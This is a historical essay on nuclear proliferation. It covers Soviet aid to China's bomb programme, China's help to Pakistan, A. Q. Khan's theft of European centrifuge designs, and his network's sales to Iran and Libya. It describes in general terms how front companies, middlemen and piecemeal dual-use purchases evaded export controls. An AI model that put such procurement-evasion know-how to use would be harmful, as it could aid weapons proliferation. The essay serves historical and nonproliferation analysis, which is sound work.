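In April 1958 Khrushchev was still assuring the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the sample bomb would come soon. That summer China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union had to support its ally publicly, at some risk of war with the United States. Then an American air-to-air missile landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked to examine it, and the Chinese delayed for months, then handed it over with a crucial part missing.

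Moscow began to stall. It asked China to build a storeroom for the bomb, rejected the storeroom as insecure, approved a better one, and still didn't send the bomb. According to Russian recollections published in 1996, the bomb and its papers sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year because nobody would give an order either way. Eventually a deputy minister phoned the party's Central Committee to ask what to do.

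In a letter to Beijing dated 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership answered that it was suspending delivery because news of the transfer could wreck the test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. It said it would reconsider in two years, and that China would have no fissile material before then anyway. The Chinese named their first bomb project "596", after the year and month of the letter.

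The test-ban talks were under way, but they were probably not Khrushchev's main reason. He had already told the minister responsible for nuclear weapons that if relations did not improve, the later China mastered atomic technology, the better. Shen and Xia argue that Mao's behaviour over Jinmen had alarmed Khrushchev, and that by 1959 he no longer needed Mao's support in Soviet politics. The Russian arms-control specialist Roland Timerbaev writes that Khrushchev feared China would drag him into a war with the West. The historian Viktor Gobarev thinks Khrushchev realised that Mao might one day use the weapons against the Soviet Union. If Gobarev is right, Khrushchev recognised the commitment problem only after he had signed the agreement.

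Kroenig cites the same Taiwan crisis as a reason for Soviet help, arguing that Moscow feared an American attack on China and wanted to strengthen its ally. The crisis came too late to explain a promise made the previous autumn, but it might help explain why the two governments signed a more detailed agreement on 29 September 1958, weeks after the shelling began. That agreement set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the projects.

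At first Moscow meant the suspension as a warning, and other military aid continued. Deliveries slowed after the two leaderships quarrelled in October 1959. The remaining nuclear specialists went home in the summer of 1960, the last by 23 August. They took important blueprints with them, although a few left papers behind for their Chinese colleagues. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the decision on the sample bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop China and deprived Moscow of its leverage.

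### How much the withdrawal delayed China

Only nine of the 30 industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help build were complete in September 1960. Nine others shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, however, was nearly finished. According to China's official history, which Ichikawa quotes, the plutonium reactor had little more than its foundations at that point, and a decision on the reprocessing plant was still pending. He thinks this partly explains why China gave priority to a uranium bomb. The official history also suggests that Kroenig's summary, in which Moscow supplied key parts for both enrichment and reprocessing plants, overstates the help with reprocessing.

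China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, seven years after the agreement in which the Soviets promised it a sample bomb. If the Soviets had stayed and the plants had opened on schedule, China might have tested in 1962 or 1963, so the withdrawal probably delayed the test by a year or two. This is a rough estimate, because projects of that size often run late anyway. In July 1959 Zhou Enlai had allowed eight years for building the bomb without Soviet help, and China took a little over five.

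There is more disagreement about how long China would have taken with no Soviet help at all. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that they had saved China at least 15 years. *China's Nuclear Programme* rejects that figure and argues that the aid hindered China in the longer term, partly because Moscow failed to deliver what it had promised. But the historian Zhihua Shen, in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, calls a test in 1964 "impossible" without the earlier aid.

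Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, because Moscow wanted credit and Beijing wanted to be seen as having done it alone. Soviet help is unlikely to have been a hindrance, since it gave China a nearly complete enrichment plant and thousands of trained people. But fifteen years looks too high, given how much the Chinese did by themselves after 1960.

### China's help to Pakistan

China and Pakistan had a common enemy in India. When India and Pakistan fought in 1965, the United States stopped selling arms to both, and China became Pakistan's main supplier. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan decided to acquire the means to build its own weapons. At the time, China regarded the Nonproliferation Treaty as an unequal treaty that protected the great powers' arsenals. It maintained that other states had a right to develop the bomb but that it would not help them, according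 to the National Security Archive (2004), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents.

China and Pakistan may have reached an understanding as early as 1974. Rediff (2013) reports that a declassified CIA estimate mentions "verbal consent (in 1974)" to help Pakistan towards a nuclear explosion. A. Q. Khan dated the deal to a 1976 meeting between the dying Mao and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Kroenig dates the transfers to between 1981 and 1986 and lists highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. The evidence for these transfers is uneven, and much of it comes from Khan.

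Khan wrote that a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 carrying five steel boxes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. Smith and Warrick published this account in 2009, when Khan was under house arrest, in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*. The Hindu reported Khan's claim that a Chinese minister "gifted" Pakistan 50 kilograms of uranium at his personal request.

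Khan had an obvious interest in showing that governments approved such transfers, and he rarely played down his own importance. But current and former American officials said that his account matched what their intelligence agencies had long believed, according to RealClearWorld's *China's Nuclear Proliferation* (2009). Apart from the transfer Khan described, Hans Kristensen, an analyst of nuclear arsenals, knew of no case in which a nuclear-armed state had given such material to a non-nuclear one for military use, according to Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*. Khan also wrote that Pakistan kept the uranium in storage until 1985, by which time it could enrich its own, so the Chinese uranium would have served mainly as insurance.

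**Enrichment.** The best evidence is a State Department paper from June 1983, in which analysts reported that Pakistan had asked China for help with enrichment and that they now believed the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material. Khan also described Chinese deliveries of uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that goes into an enrichment plant. Pakistan's centrifuges were based on stolen European designs, so China was probably helping to get a plant running rather than supplying the basic technology. In 1995, well after Kroenig's end date, a Chinese firm sold Pakistan magnets for enrichment equipment. The National Security Archive suggests that China's central authorities may not have controlled the sale.

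According to Khan, the uranium came with the blueprint of a bomb that China had already tested. A reader's comment on *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017) says that Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, identifies the design as CHIC-4 and says that Pakistan based its own bomb on it. Better evidence emerged when Libya gave up its nuclear programme and investigators found Chinese-language material among the weapon documents Libya had received from Pakistan. Before then, there was no conclusive public evidence tying China to Pakistan's bomb.

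China may have started helping with the design before 1981. When the CIA compiled *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1979), American officials had only soft evidence, and censors have blacked out most of it. Even in 1983 the State Department described Chinese help with the design only as possible. Deccan Chronicle's *CIA in 1970s knew about Sino-Pak nuclear cooperation* therefore seems to go too far in saying that the CIA knew by the late 1970s that China had given Pakistan design information.

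### Denials, and why they cost little

In 1982 Chinese diplomats told the Americans that China would not help any country to develop nuclear weapons. When asked specifically about Pakistan, they refused to give what the American embassy called an "unequivocal answer". In January 1984 the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, made a public statement on proliferation during a visit to Washington. Paul Wolfowitz, then a State Department official, wrote in a memorandum that the statement was meant to settle the concern about "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan", so American diplomats evidently accepted by then that the assistance had taken place.

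If Kroenig's dates are right, the assistance continued for two more years. Chinese diplomats denied further reports in 1989, and American officials were still worried in late 1992, the year China joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. After the discovery in Libya, China's foreign ministry announced an investigation. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the 2009 report "baseless", according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009).

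Washington never publicly raised the uranium transfer or imposed direct sanctions on China for it. It needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and American companies hoped to sell China billions of dollars' worth of reactors. Beijing had encouraged this thinking in 1979, when it advised the Americans that punishing Pakistan while China and the United States both needed it against the Soviet Union would be "cutting off your nose to spite your face". Chinese leaders would have had good reason to think punishment unlikely.

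### What Pakistan gave in return

In September 1976 Khan went to Beijing with the Pakistani delegation to Mao's funeral and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the centrifuge technology he had taken from the Netherlands. China was struggling with enrichment. Pakistan later helped it build a plant at Hanzhong, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). This account also rests largely on Khan's word. If he was right, Pakistan obtained a weapon design partly in exchange for stolen centrifuge technology.

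In the 1960s Pakistan apparently let the Chinese examine American F-104 fighters, in breach of its agreement with the Pentagon, and China gave Pakistan generous interest-free loans. In the 1980s senior CIA officials expected Pakistan to share advanced American radar with China too, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

Kroenig's theory fits this case much better than it fits the Soviet one. China shared a dangerous enemy with Pakistan and had no superpower patron to offend. It is debatable whether China could have projected power over Pakistan, because some of the world's highest mountains run along their shared border. The quality of the help also suggests a strategic motive. Moscow described an old design to China in lectures and withheld the sample bomb, whereas China apparently gave Pakistan a tested design and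 the material to go with it, so it evidently wanted Pakistan to succeed. The centrifuges may have made the decision easier, but if Khan's dates are correct, China kept helping long after it had learned about them.

### The Manhattan Project's secrets

Some veterans of the American programme maintain that the atomic bomb "was invented only once", as The New York Times put it in a phrase quoted by Good Authority, and that spies and governments then spread it around the world. If they are right, information stolen from the wartime Manhattan Project should have reached Pakistan through the Soviet Union and then China.

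The Soviet Union's use of stolen American work is well established. Spies passed it to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to *Soviet atomic bomb project* (2019). In 1951 the Soviets tested a version that weighed half as much and was twice as powerful. Weapons and Warfare adds that Kurchatov's physicists would eventually have built a bomb without the spies.

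In 1958, the Soviet lecturers taught the Chinese from a 1951 design, presumably this one. So some American information very probably reached China, but Soviet scientists had reworked it first.

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of American weapons laboratories, allege a more direct route in their book *The Nuclear Express*. They write that Moscow freely shared its stolen atomic secrets with Mao, and that Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviets inside the Manhattan Project, briefed a leading Chinese bomb scientist in 1959. Frog in a Well, a history blog, discusses these claims with some scepticism. The first fits badly with the restrictions that Shen and Xia describe. The second could be true, but Fuchs would have been describing the Nagasaki bomb to people who had already heard about a better bomb in 1958.

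It is unknown how much of this survived in the design that Pakistan received. Chinese scientists worked for four years after the Soviets left and built a uranium bomb, whereas the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Their general approach may well have come from the American design, but no public document traces any part of Pakistan's blueprint to the Manhattan Project.

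## Pakistan's theft of European centrifuge designs

The route from Europe to Pakistan's centrifuges is much easier to trace than any route from the Manhattan Project to Pakistan's bomb design, because one man carried the technology and the firms and governments he took it from left plenty of records. Some of them were careless and others kept selling parts after they had reason to stop, but none chose to help Pakistan.

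### Khan at FDO

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco, a joint company, to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined FDO, a laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no clearance for the plant, but he went back many times with his employers' consent.

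*Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file, attributes Khan's access to secret documents to mistakes rather than infiltration. FDO had hired him to work on classified documents, and through a misunderstanding it gave him secret Urenco papers that his clearance did not cover. A foreigner needed approval from all three governments, but the security officer responsible never told the commission that decided such cases. FDO also let Khan take documents home to translate, and his wife helped him. In late 1974 he spent 16 days translating papers on the more advanced German machines.

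By then he had offered his services to Pakistan in a letter to Prime Minister Bhutto that September, four months after India's nuclear test. The British file contains no sign that he joined FDO as a spy, and he may well have become one because of India's test. Laufer, however, reports that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started, because he kept asking about matters outside his own work. If so, it is hard to understand why anyone gave him the German papers two years later.

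Pakistan started buying centrifuge equipment in Europe in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. In October FDO moved him to other work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and never came back to his job.

Accounts differ on what Khan took. Laufer lists copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. But in January 2006 the Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the lower house of parliament that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only his knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and his contacts with them. A member replied that inspectors had since found blueprints in Iran that seemed to be the same ones.

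Dutch ministers had reason to make the loss look small. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on nuclear energy, a secret government report found in 1979 that Khan had learned about an especially advanced centrifuge, the 4M, but the version given to parliament left this out. Pakistan adapted its first two centrifuge models from Urenco designs, so Khan must have taken a great deal of design information with him, whether as copied drawings or as his own notes.

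### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious in 1975. That summer Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman called FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. Nothing seemed to happen, so he called again. The Dutch Interior Ministry's inquiry into whether the state had wronged him, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), accepted that he made these calls but could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

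In September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, Veerman described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's management. An officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, was present. The next summer Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. He later told the BVD that a director had said it would be better to burn the letter. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, saying it had too little work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority concluded in 2020 that the dismissal was probably connected to his warnings.

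Veerman's memory was not always reliable. He estimated that the security service (BVD) and the police had questioned him about 30 times, but the surviving files show three interviews with the BVD and one with the police. He also told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but the government's 1979 inquiry dated his warning to September 1976.

Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan by listening to Veerman, and the dates support his doubt. Khan had translated the German papers months before Veerman's first call, so an investigation in 1975 would probably have come too late to protect the designs. It might still have kept Khan in the Netherlands, leaving Pakistan with some drawings but nobody who had spent three years among the people who built the machines.

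### The CIA and the failed prosecution

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation for why nobody arrested Khan. In 2005 he told a radio programme that the CIA had asked the Dutch to hold off in 1975 and again in 1986. The Americans preferred to "let him go" and follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*.

This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Lubbers was speaking 30 years later, and no public document confirms his account. Laufer also mentions two American requests but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Dutch justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, said the files showed no American influence. Members of parliament were unimpressed, since Donner also had to admit that the criminal file on Khan had disappeared. State archive inspectors thought officials had probably destroyed it under the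 normal rules.

For several years the Dutch seem not to have grasped how serious the loss was. Khan kept visiting the Netherlands after 1975, and the government did not set up an inquiry until 1979. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell London, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates.

In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, the charge concerned two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, rather than the theft itself. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because Khan had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again because they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover the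 documents he had taken there.

### What Pakistan still lacked

Khan brought Pakistan a design that already worked, so its engineers did not have to find one by trial and error. He also knew which firms made the parts. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, suggests that the list of suppliers may have been more valuable than the designs. That is plausible, because a country with little precision industry could not use the designs until it found someone to make the parts.

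But Pakistan still had no enrichment plant, few of the necessary materials and hardly anyone who had built a centrifuge. Khan's knowledge was incomplete enough that, after he got home, he kept writing to people at FDO and Urenco for more information. He or his intermediaries offered some of them trips to Pakistan. According to the lawyer who later defended FDO, the company sent components to Pakistan at Khan's request. China apparently also supplied uranium for the centrifuges.

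A willing supplier would have sent engineers, as the Soviet Union did for China. Pakistan had to replace the tacit knowledge such engineers would have brought with practice and whatever it could buy.

### Why export controls missed the purchases

Khan's programme bought what it needed piece by piece. Mian's *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) describes a network of embassies, front companies, false customers and Pakistanis living abroad, which paid whatever it took to make a deal. This was a state operation, and declassified American papers from 1987 describe the network as having Islamabad's "approval, protection, and funding", according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

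Pakistan was mostly buying dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, and these were legal to export at the time, so they did not need to be smuggled. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a list of goods that members could export only under safeguards, but it covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use.

The partly state-owned Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie supplied some 6,200 steel tubes in 1976, after an order came through Pakistan's embassy in Bonn. Its manager called them "very common tubes" that anyone could order anywhere. A Dutch official admitted to American diplomats that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, but said traders should have recognised a possible nuclear use and applied for one. The company kept exporting after the government had warned it to stop, both orally and in writing, according to *The Khan Affair* (U.S. Embassy in The Hague,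 1980).

Britain discovered the same gap in 1978, when Pakistan was buying electrical equipment for centrifuges from a British-based subsidiary of an American company. The British government banned such exports, though too late to stop one shipment, and asked other governments to do the same. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes the mixed response. The Swedes worried about how to control goods that were not on the list. A West German diplomat thought his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a lot there.

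Over the next three years the United States made about 300 diplomatic protests to stop particular sales. The American arms-control agency, which prepared them, claimed in 1981 that tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years. The agency was judging its own work, so it may have overstated the delay. But the protests did stop some sales, including a Swiss sale of centrifuge rotors, and each refusal forced Pakistan to find another seller or make the part itself.

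Many suppliers knew or guessed what they were contributing to. Some told themselves that others would sell if they refused. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and lifelong friend of Khan's, said he had worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. He was proud of his part in Pakistan's bomb, which he believed had prevented wars. The penalties were light. After about 30 years in the trade, Slebos received a one-year sentence in 2005, eight months of it suspended, and a fine of €100,000.

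Pakistan's government had little to fear either. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 but offered to waive the sanctions nine months later, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1982 an American envoy, Vernon Walters, secretly confronted Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, with evidence of a new round of covert buying, but the aid continued.

### How much time the theft saved

Khan began centrifuge work in Pakistan in 1976, first under the country's atomic energy commission. He quarrelled with its staff, and that July Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, which built the plant at Kahuta. According to Laufer, Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, two years and four months after Khan left the Netherlands.

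It is less clear when Pakistan first made weapons-grade uranium. Khan claimed that Kahuta was producing it by 1982. Laufer says only that Pakistan had enough for one weapon by the mid-1980s. According to the Hindustan Times' *Pak's illegal nuclear procurement exposed in 1987*, Michael Armacost, a senior American official, said in 1987 that Kahuta had apparently enriched uranium beyond 90 per cent. Kahuta could have reached that level years earlier.

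Khan had a strong reason to prefer an early date, because he was competing with the atomic energy commission for credit. His own claim that the Chinese uranium stayed in storage until 1985 also fits the later date better. Pakistan took six or seven years to get from the theft to weapons-grade uranium if Khan's date is right, and nine or ten if the later one is.

Any estimate of the time Pakistan saved depends on a guess about how long it would have needed without Khan's information. Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser who has studied centrifuge development in twenty countries, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He found that 14 countries had managed it with very modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission,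 had reached a similar conclusion in a secret study, but added that a less developed country would need help from more experienced ones to build a centrifuge quickly.

If Kemp is right, a Pakistani team that started from scratch in 1976 might have had a working machine by about 1980 or 1981, so the theft would have saved two or three years. The saving would be more like six or seven years if the team had struggled for most of a decade. Pakistan had already enriched uranium by April 1978. American officials were evidently underestimating it that September, when they leaned towards the slower estimate and spoke of "enormous" problems in developing centrifuges.

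The stolen designs probably saved Pakistan two to five years, though this is a rough guess and the true figure could be as low as one year or as high as eight. They spared Pakistan the design work and some of the search for suppliers, but it still had to build and run a plant, which was slow. If the American claim that export controls caused a two-year delay is also right, the controls offset a large part of the time Khan had saved.

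The theft may have mattered more than this estimate implies, because Pakistan's other route to fissile material had failed. France cancelled its contract for a reprocessing plant in 1978, and the half-built plant stayed empty for decades. Without centrifuges, Pakistan might have had no fissile material of its own in the 1980s. It might still have had the uranium from China, although China might have been less generous to a partner with no centrifuge technology to offer in return.

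### From buying to selling

By about 1985 Pakistan was replacing its first type of centrifuge with a faster one, also based on a Urenco design. This left Khan with machines and parts the programme no longer needed. Around the same time, he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan required. Western intelligence agencies apparently assumed that everything he ordered was for Pakistan.

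Khan also had the rest of what a seller needs: working designs, staff who had learned to run them, and middlemen who knew which firms would take an order without asking many questions. Those middlemen had an interest in finding new customers. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, write that Khan and his associates slowly turned the import operation into an export business, partly for profit and partly to bring their collaborators more work.

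Pakistan's government had already paid for the surplus machines and for most of the network, so the first sales would cost Khan very little.

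## The Khan network's sales to Iran and Libya

Khan had surplus machines and idle middlemen, and Iran became his first foreign customer. Over the next two decades the network also supplied Libya and North Korea, and offered its services to several other states. Iran bought a modest amount of equipment, much of it second-hand, but eventually ran thousands of centrifuges. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant and also received a weapon design, but never enriched any uranium.

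### Who did what

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published one of the fullest descriptions of the network, after his officers questioned B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai. Tahir took over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory, through which he met Khan and the Europeans who were buying centrifuge parts for Pakistan. The police report calls the group "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy". The rest of the evidence largely supports this description, though Tahir had good reason to say that nobody was in charge.

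Khan supplied the know-how, the first machines and the contacts with foreign governments. Tahir organised manufacturing and shipping and handled much of the money. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, prepared some centrifuge parts and found European companies to make others. His son Urs supervised production in Malaysia, and another son, Marco, owned a company that imported machines for the factory there. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer* (Albright, 2023) uses the Swiss prosecution to show that the family also gave Libya technical data and training.

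The Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir ordered 14 types of aluminium part, supposedly for the oil and gas industry, and the factory sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police put the order at 13 million ringgit, which matches the $3.4 million in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005). Laufer gives $13 million, probably by mistaking ringgit for dollars. Urs Tinner took back his drawings whenever the staff finished a part. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

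The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. This is plausible, since Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not tell from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. There is still a reason for some caution, because the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company was the Malaysian prime minister's son.

The network could replace a factory like SCOPE fairly easily. Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey, and Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE produced only 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. About half a dozen workshops on several continents shared the work. The network could also replace its advisers. According to Tahir, Urs Tinner got the job at SCOPE after a British businessman proved unsuitable.

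The rotors, the fast-spinning core of a centrifuge, were harder to obtain. A South African company tried and failed to make them for the faster of Pakistan's two centrifuge types, and Libya never received any. Tahir, who knew both the customers and the suppliers, would probably also have been hard to replace.

Khan seems to have become less necessary to the network over time. Pakistan forced him to retire from his laboratory in March 2001, yet the largest deliveries to Libya came afterwards. By then other members had copies of the designs, though they probably still needed Khan for things only Pakistan could provide, such as finished centrifuges.

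### What Iran bought

Iran had tried to buy nuclear facilities openly and mostly failed. In the mid-1980s it decided to get enrichment technology on the black market, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). The prime minister endorsed the purchase in March 1987.

Iran has produced only one record of the network's offer, a handwritten page. The IAEA (2006) reported that the page lists a disassembled centrifuge with drawings. According to a Japanese-language summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, it also lists some of the components for 2,000 more centrifuges. The offer also included equipment for converting enriched uranium to metal and casting it, a step towards making weapon parts. Laufer cites reported prices from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

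Iran says it took only drawings, specifications and some components of two centrifuges and declined the casting equipment. However, it also had a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres. Iran told inspectors that it had never asked for this document and that the document had arrived with the centrifuge papers.

That is possible, since a salesman might well include a sample of what else he had to offer. The IAEA saw no sign that Iran had done such casting, and it found Iran's account of the 1987 centrifuge purchase consistent with other evidence. But much of that evidence came from Iranian officials and network members, who shared an interest in denying any sale of weapon technology.

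For the next six years Iran assigned just three researchers to the project and, by its own account, did not ask the network for help. A second round of sales followed. Iran says the network approached it in 1993, but the IAEA could not confirm this. Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan had him ship two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases to the Dubai apartment where Khan stayed on his visits.

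Albright and Hinderstein say that these deliveries included 500 machines of Pakistan's older type. Together, these machines could have made about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods, so the network may have been paid twice for some of them.

Iran complained that the parts were poor. To make up for this, the network gave Iran a full set of general drawings for Pakistan's faster centrifuge at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Copying the drawings cost the network nothing. Laufer also mentions suspicions that components for the faster machine reached Iran around this time, but the IAEA later found no credible evidence of that. Iran says it did no work on the new design until 2002 because it could not yet master the manufacturing.

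### How much the network helped Iran

Iran first tested the older centrifuges successfully at the end of the 1990s, more than ten years after it received the drawings. Pakistan enriched its first uranium less than two and a half years after Khan came home. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Pakistan put far more people and money into the work, but it also had Khan's experience. Iran held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and its staff sent technical questions, but this evidently helped much less than having an experienced person on site.

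Once Iran could make centrifuges, it installed them quickly. By November 2007 it had 2,952 at Natanz, in 18 groups of 164, and was enriching uranium to the low levels used in power reactors.

Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, think it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. They add that even a few drawings and components let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Kemp, however, finds that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge unaided. If he is right, a serious Iranian effort in 1987 might have produced a working machine sooner than the imported design did.

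Iran did not make a serious effort in 1987, and it might never have started without a proven design to copy. Its main difficulty was making reliable parts, and the network helped only a little with that. The network probably saved Iran a few years. The drawings saved most of that time, since 500 worn centrifuges would have made little difference to a country that later built thousands.

### Libya's order

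Khan first offered to sell centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984. A senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry to use it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Libya continued to lack both for the next twenty years.

Libya already had a foreign expert helping its technicians develop a centrifuge, but when he left in 1992, after about a decade, they still had no working machine. Meanwhile Libya had gone back to Khan, and in January 1991 it received some drawings and components, which Libyan officials thought were poor value. The United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and took some.

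Libya tried again in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and components for another 200. In September 2000 it received two of the faster type, one of which was unfit for use with uranium. Libya then ordered 5,000 of the faster type and later raised the order to 10,000, along with all the equipment needed to run them.

Each centrifuge had about 100 different components, so the network had to find roughly a million parts. The finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and a workshop where Libya could eventually make its own centrifuge parts. According to Tahir, seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn how to use one of the workshop's machines.

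Libya received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002. The Chinese-language papers among them tied China to Pakistan's bomb, but the key documents and all the drawings were in English. Handwritten notes recorded lectures by named Chinese experts and mocked Khan's rival, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Libya handed the documents to inspectors in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop.

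Albright and Hinderstein report that the drawings covered 95 to 97 per cent of the weapon. The weapon appeared to be a warhead that China had tested on a missile in 1966, which is consistent with identifying Pakistan's design as CHIC-4. It was too large for Libya's own missiles.

Nobody seems to know exactly what Libya paid. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that the agency had believed the price was $100 million. The Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million, according to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Middlemen may have taken some of the difference, or the two sides may have been counting different things.

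### Why so little was running

When Libya renounced its programme in December 2003, it had no working enrichment plant. It had successfully tested a single centrifuge in October 2000, three years after the first ones arrived. It then began installing linked groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had completed none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. It had never put uranium into any of them. Components for the faster centrifuges had been arriving for a year, but they did not include rotors, so Libya could not assemble a complete machine.

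The IAEA concluded that Libya could not have designed or manufactured weapon components either. Libya said it had not worked with the weapon documents, and inspectors who visited its military research institutes found nothing to contradict this.

Libya had money and eventually most of the drawings, but it lacked experienced engineers, a precision industry and officials who could manage a complicated project. RUSI's commentary describes two explanations for the failure. Some researchers stress that illicit networks struggle to transfer expertise, while others stress the weakness of the Libyan state, which left much of the equipment barely unpacked. These explanations are hard to separate, because a better-run state would have trained more people and kept them on the project.

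The seller's failings mattered too. The network was motivated by profit and had little to lose if the plant never worked. It promised Libya continuing technical help and gave a few training courses, but some of the parts Libya paid for never came. China, by contrast, had kept technicians in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was running.

Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That seems optimistic about Libya's abilities. It had failed to finish three small groups of the simpler centrifuge, 92 machines in total, and the network had not solved the rotor problem. But foreign specialists might have come to do the work if Libya had kept paying.

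### How the network was exposed

Western governments had clues for many years. From 1987 Khan's laboratory published technical papers with details that the United States and Europe would normally have kept secret. By the early 1990s intelligence agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran. In 1995 inspectors in Iraq found a memorandum from October 1990 describing an offer of a weapon design and help with enrichment from a man who said he represented Khan. Iraqi intelligence officers thought he wanted money, and Iraq's nuclear scientists worried that the offer was a trap. They asked for a sample, but later said none ever came.

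American intelligence had penetrated at least part of the network by 2000. Swissinfo reported that Urs Tinner later claimed in a Swiss documentary to have tipped off American spies about Libya's programme. If so, the man supervising production in Malaysia was an informant, though it is unclear when he began to help.

In 2003 the United States and Britain decided to act. On 4 October a German-owned ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya. According to one account, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse. They held about 25,000 centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

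The search missed Turkish-made parts on the same ship, and these continued on to Libya. Tahir said that he sent another consignment two weeks later and that it also got through. The Malaysian police found this suspicious, but Albright and Hinderstein blame incomplete intelligence. In March 2004 another container from the BBC China reached Libya, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

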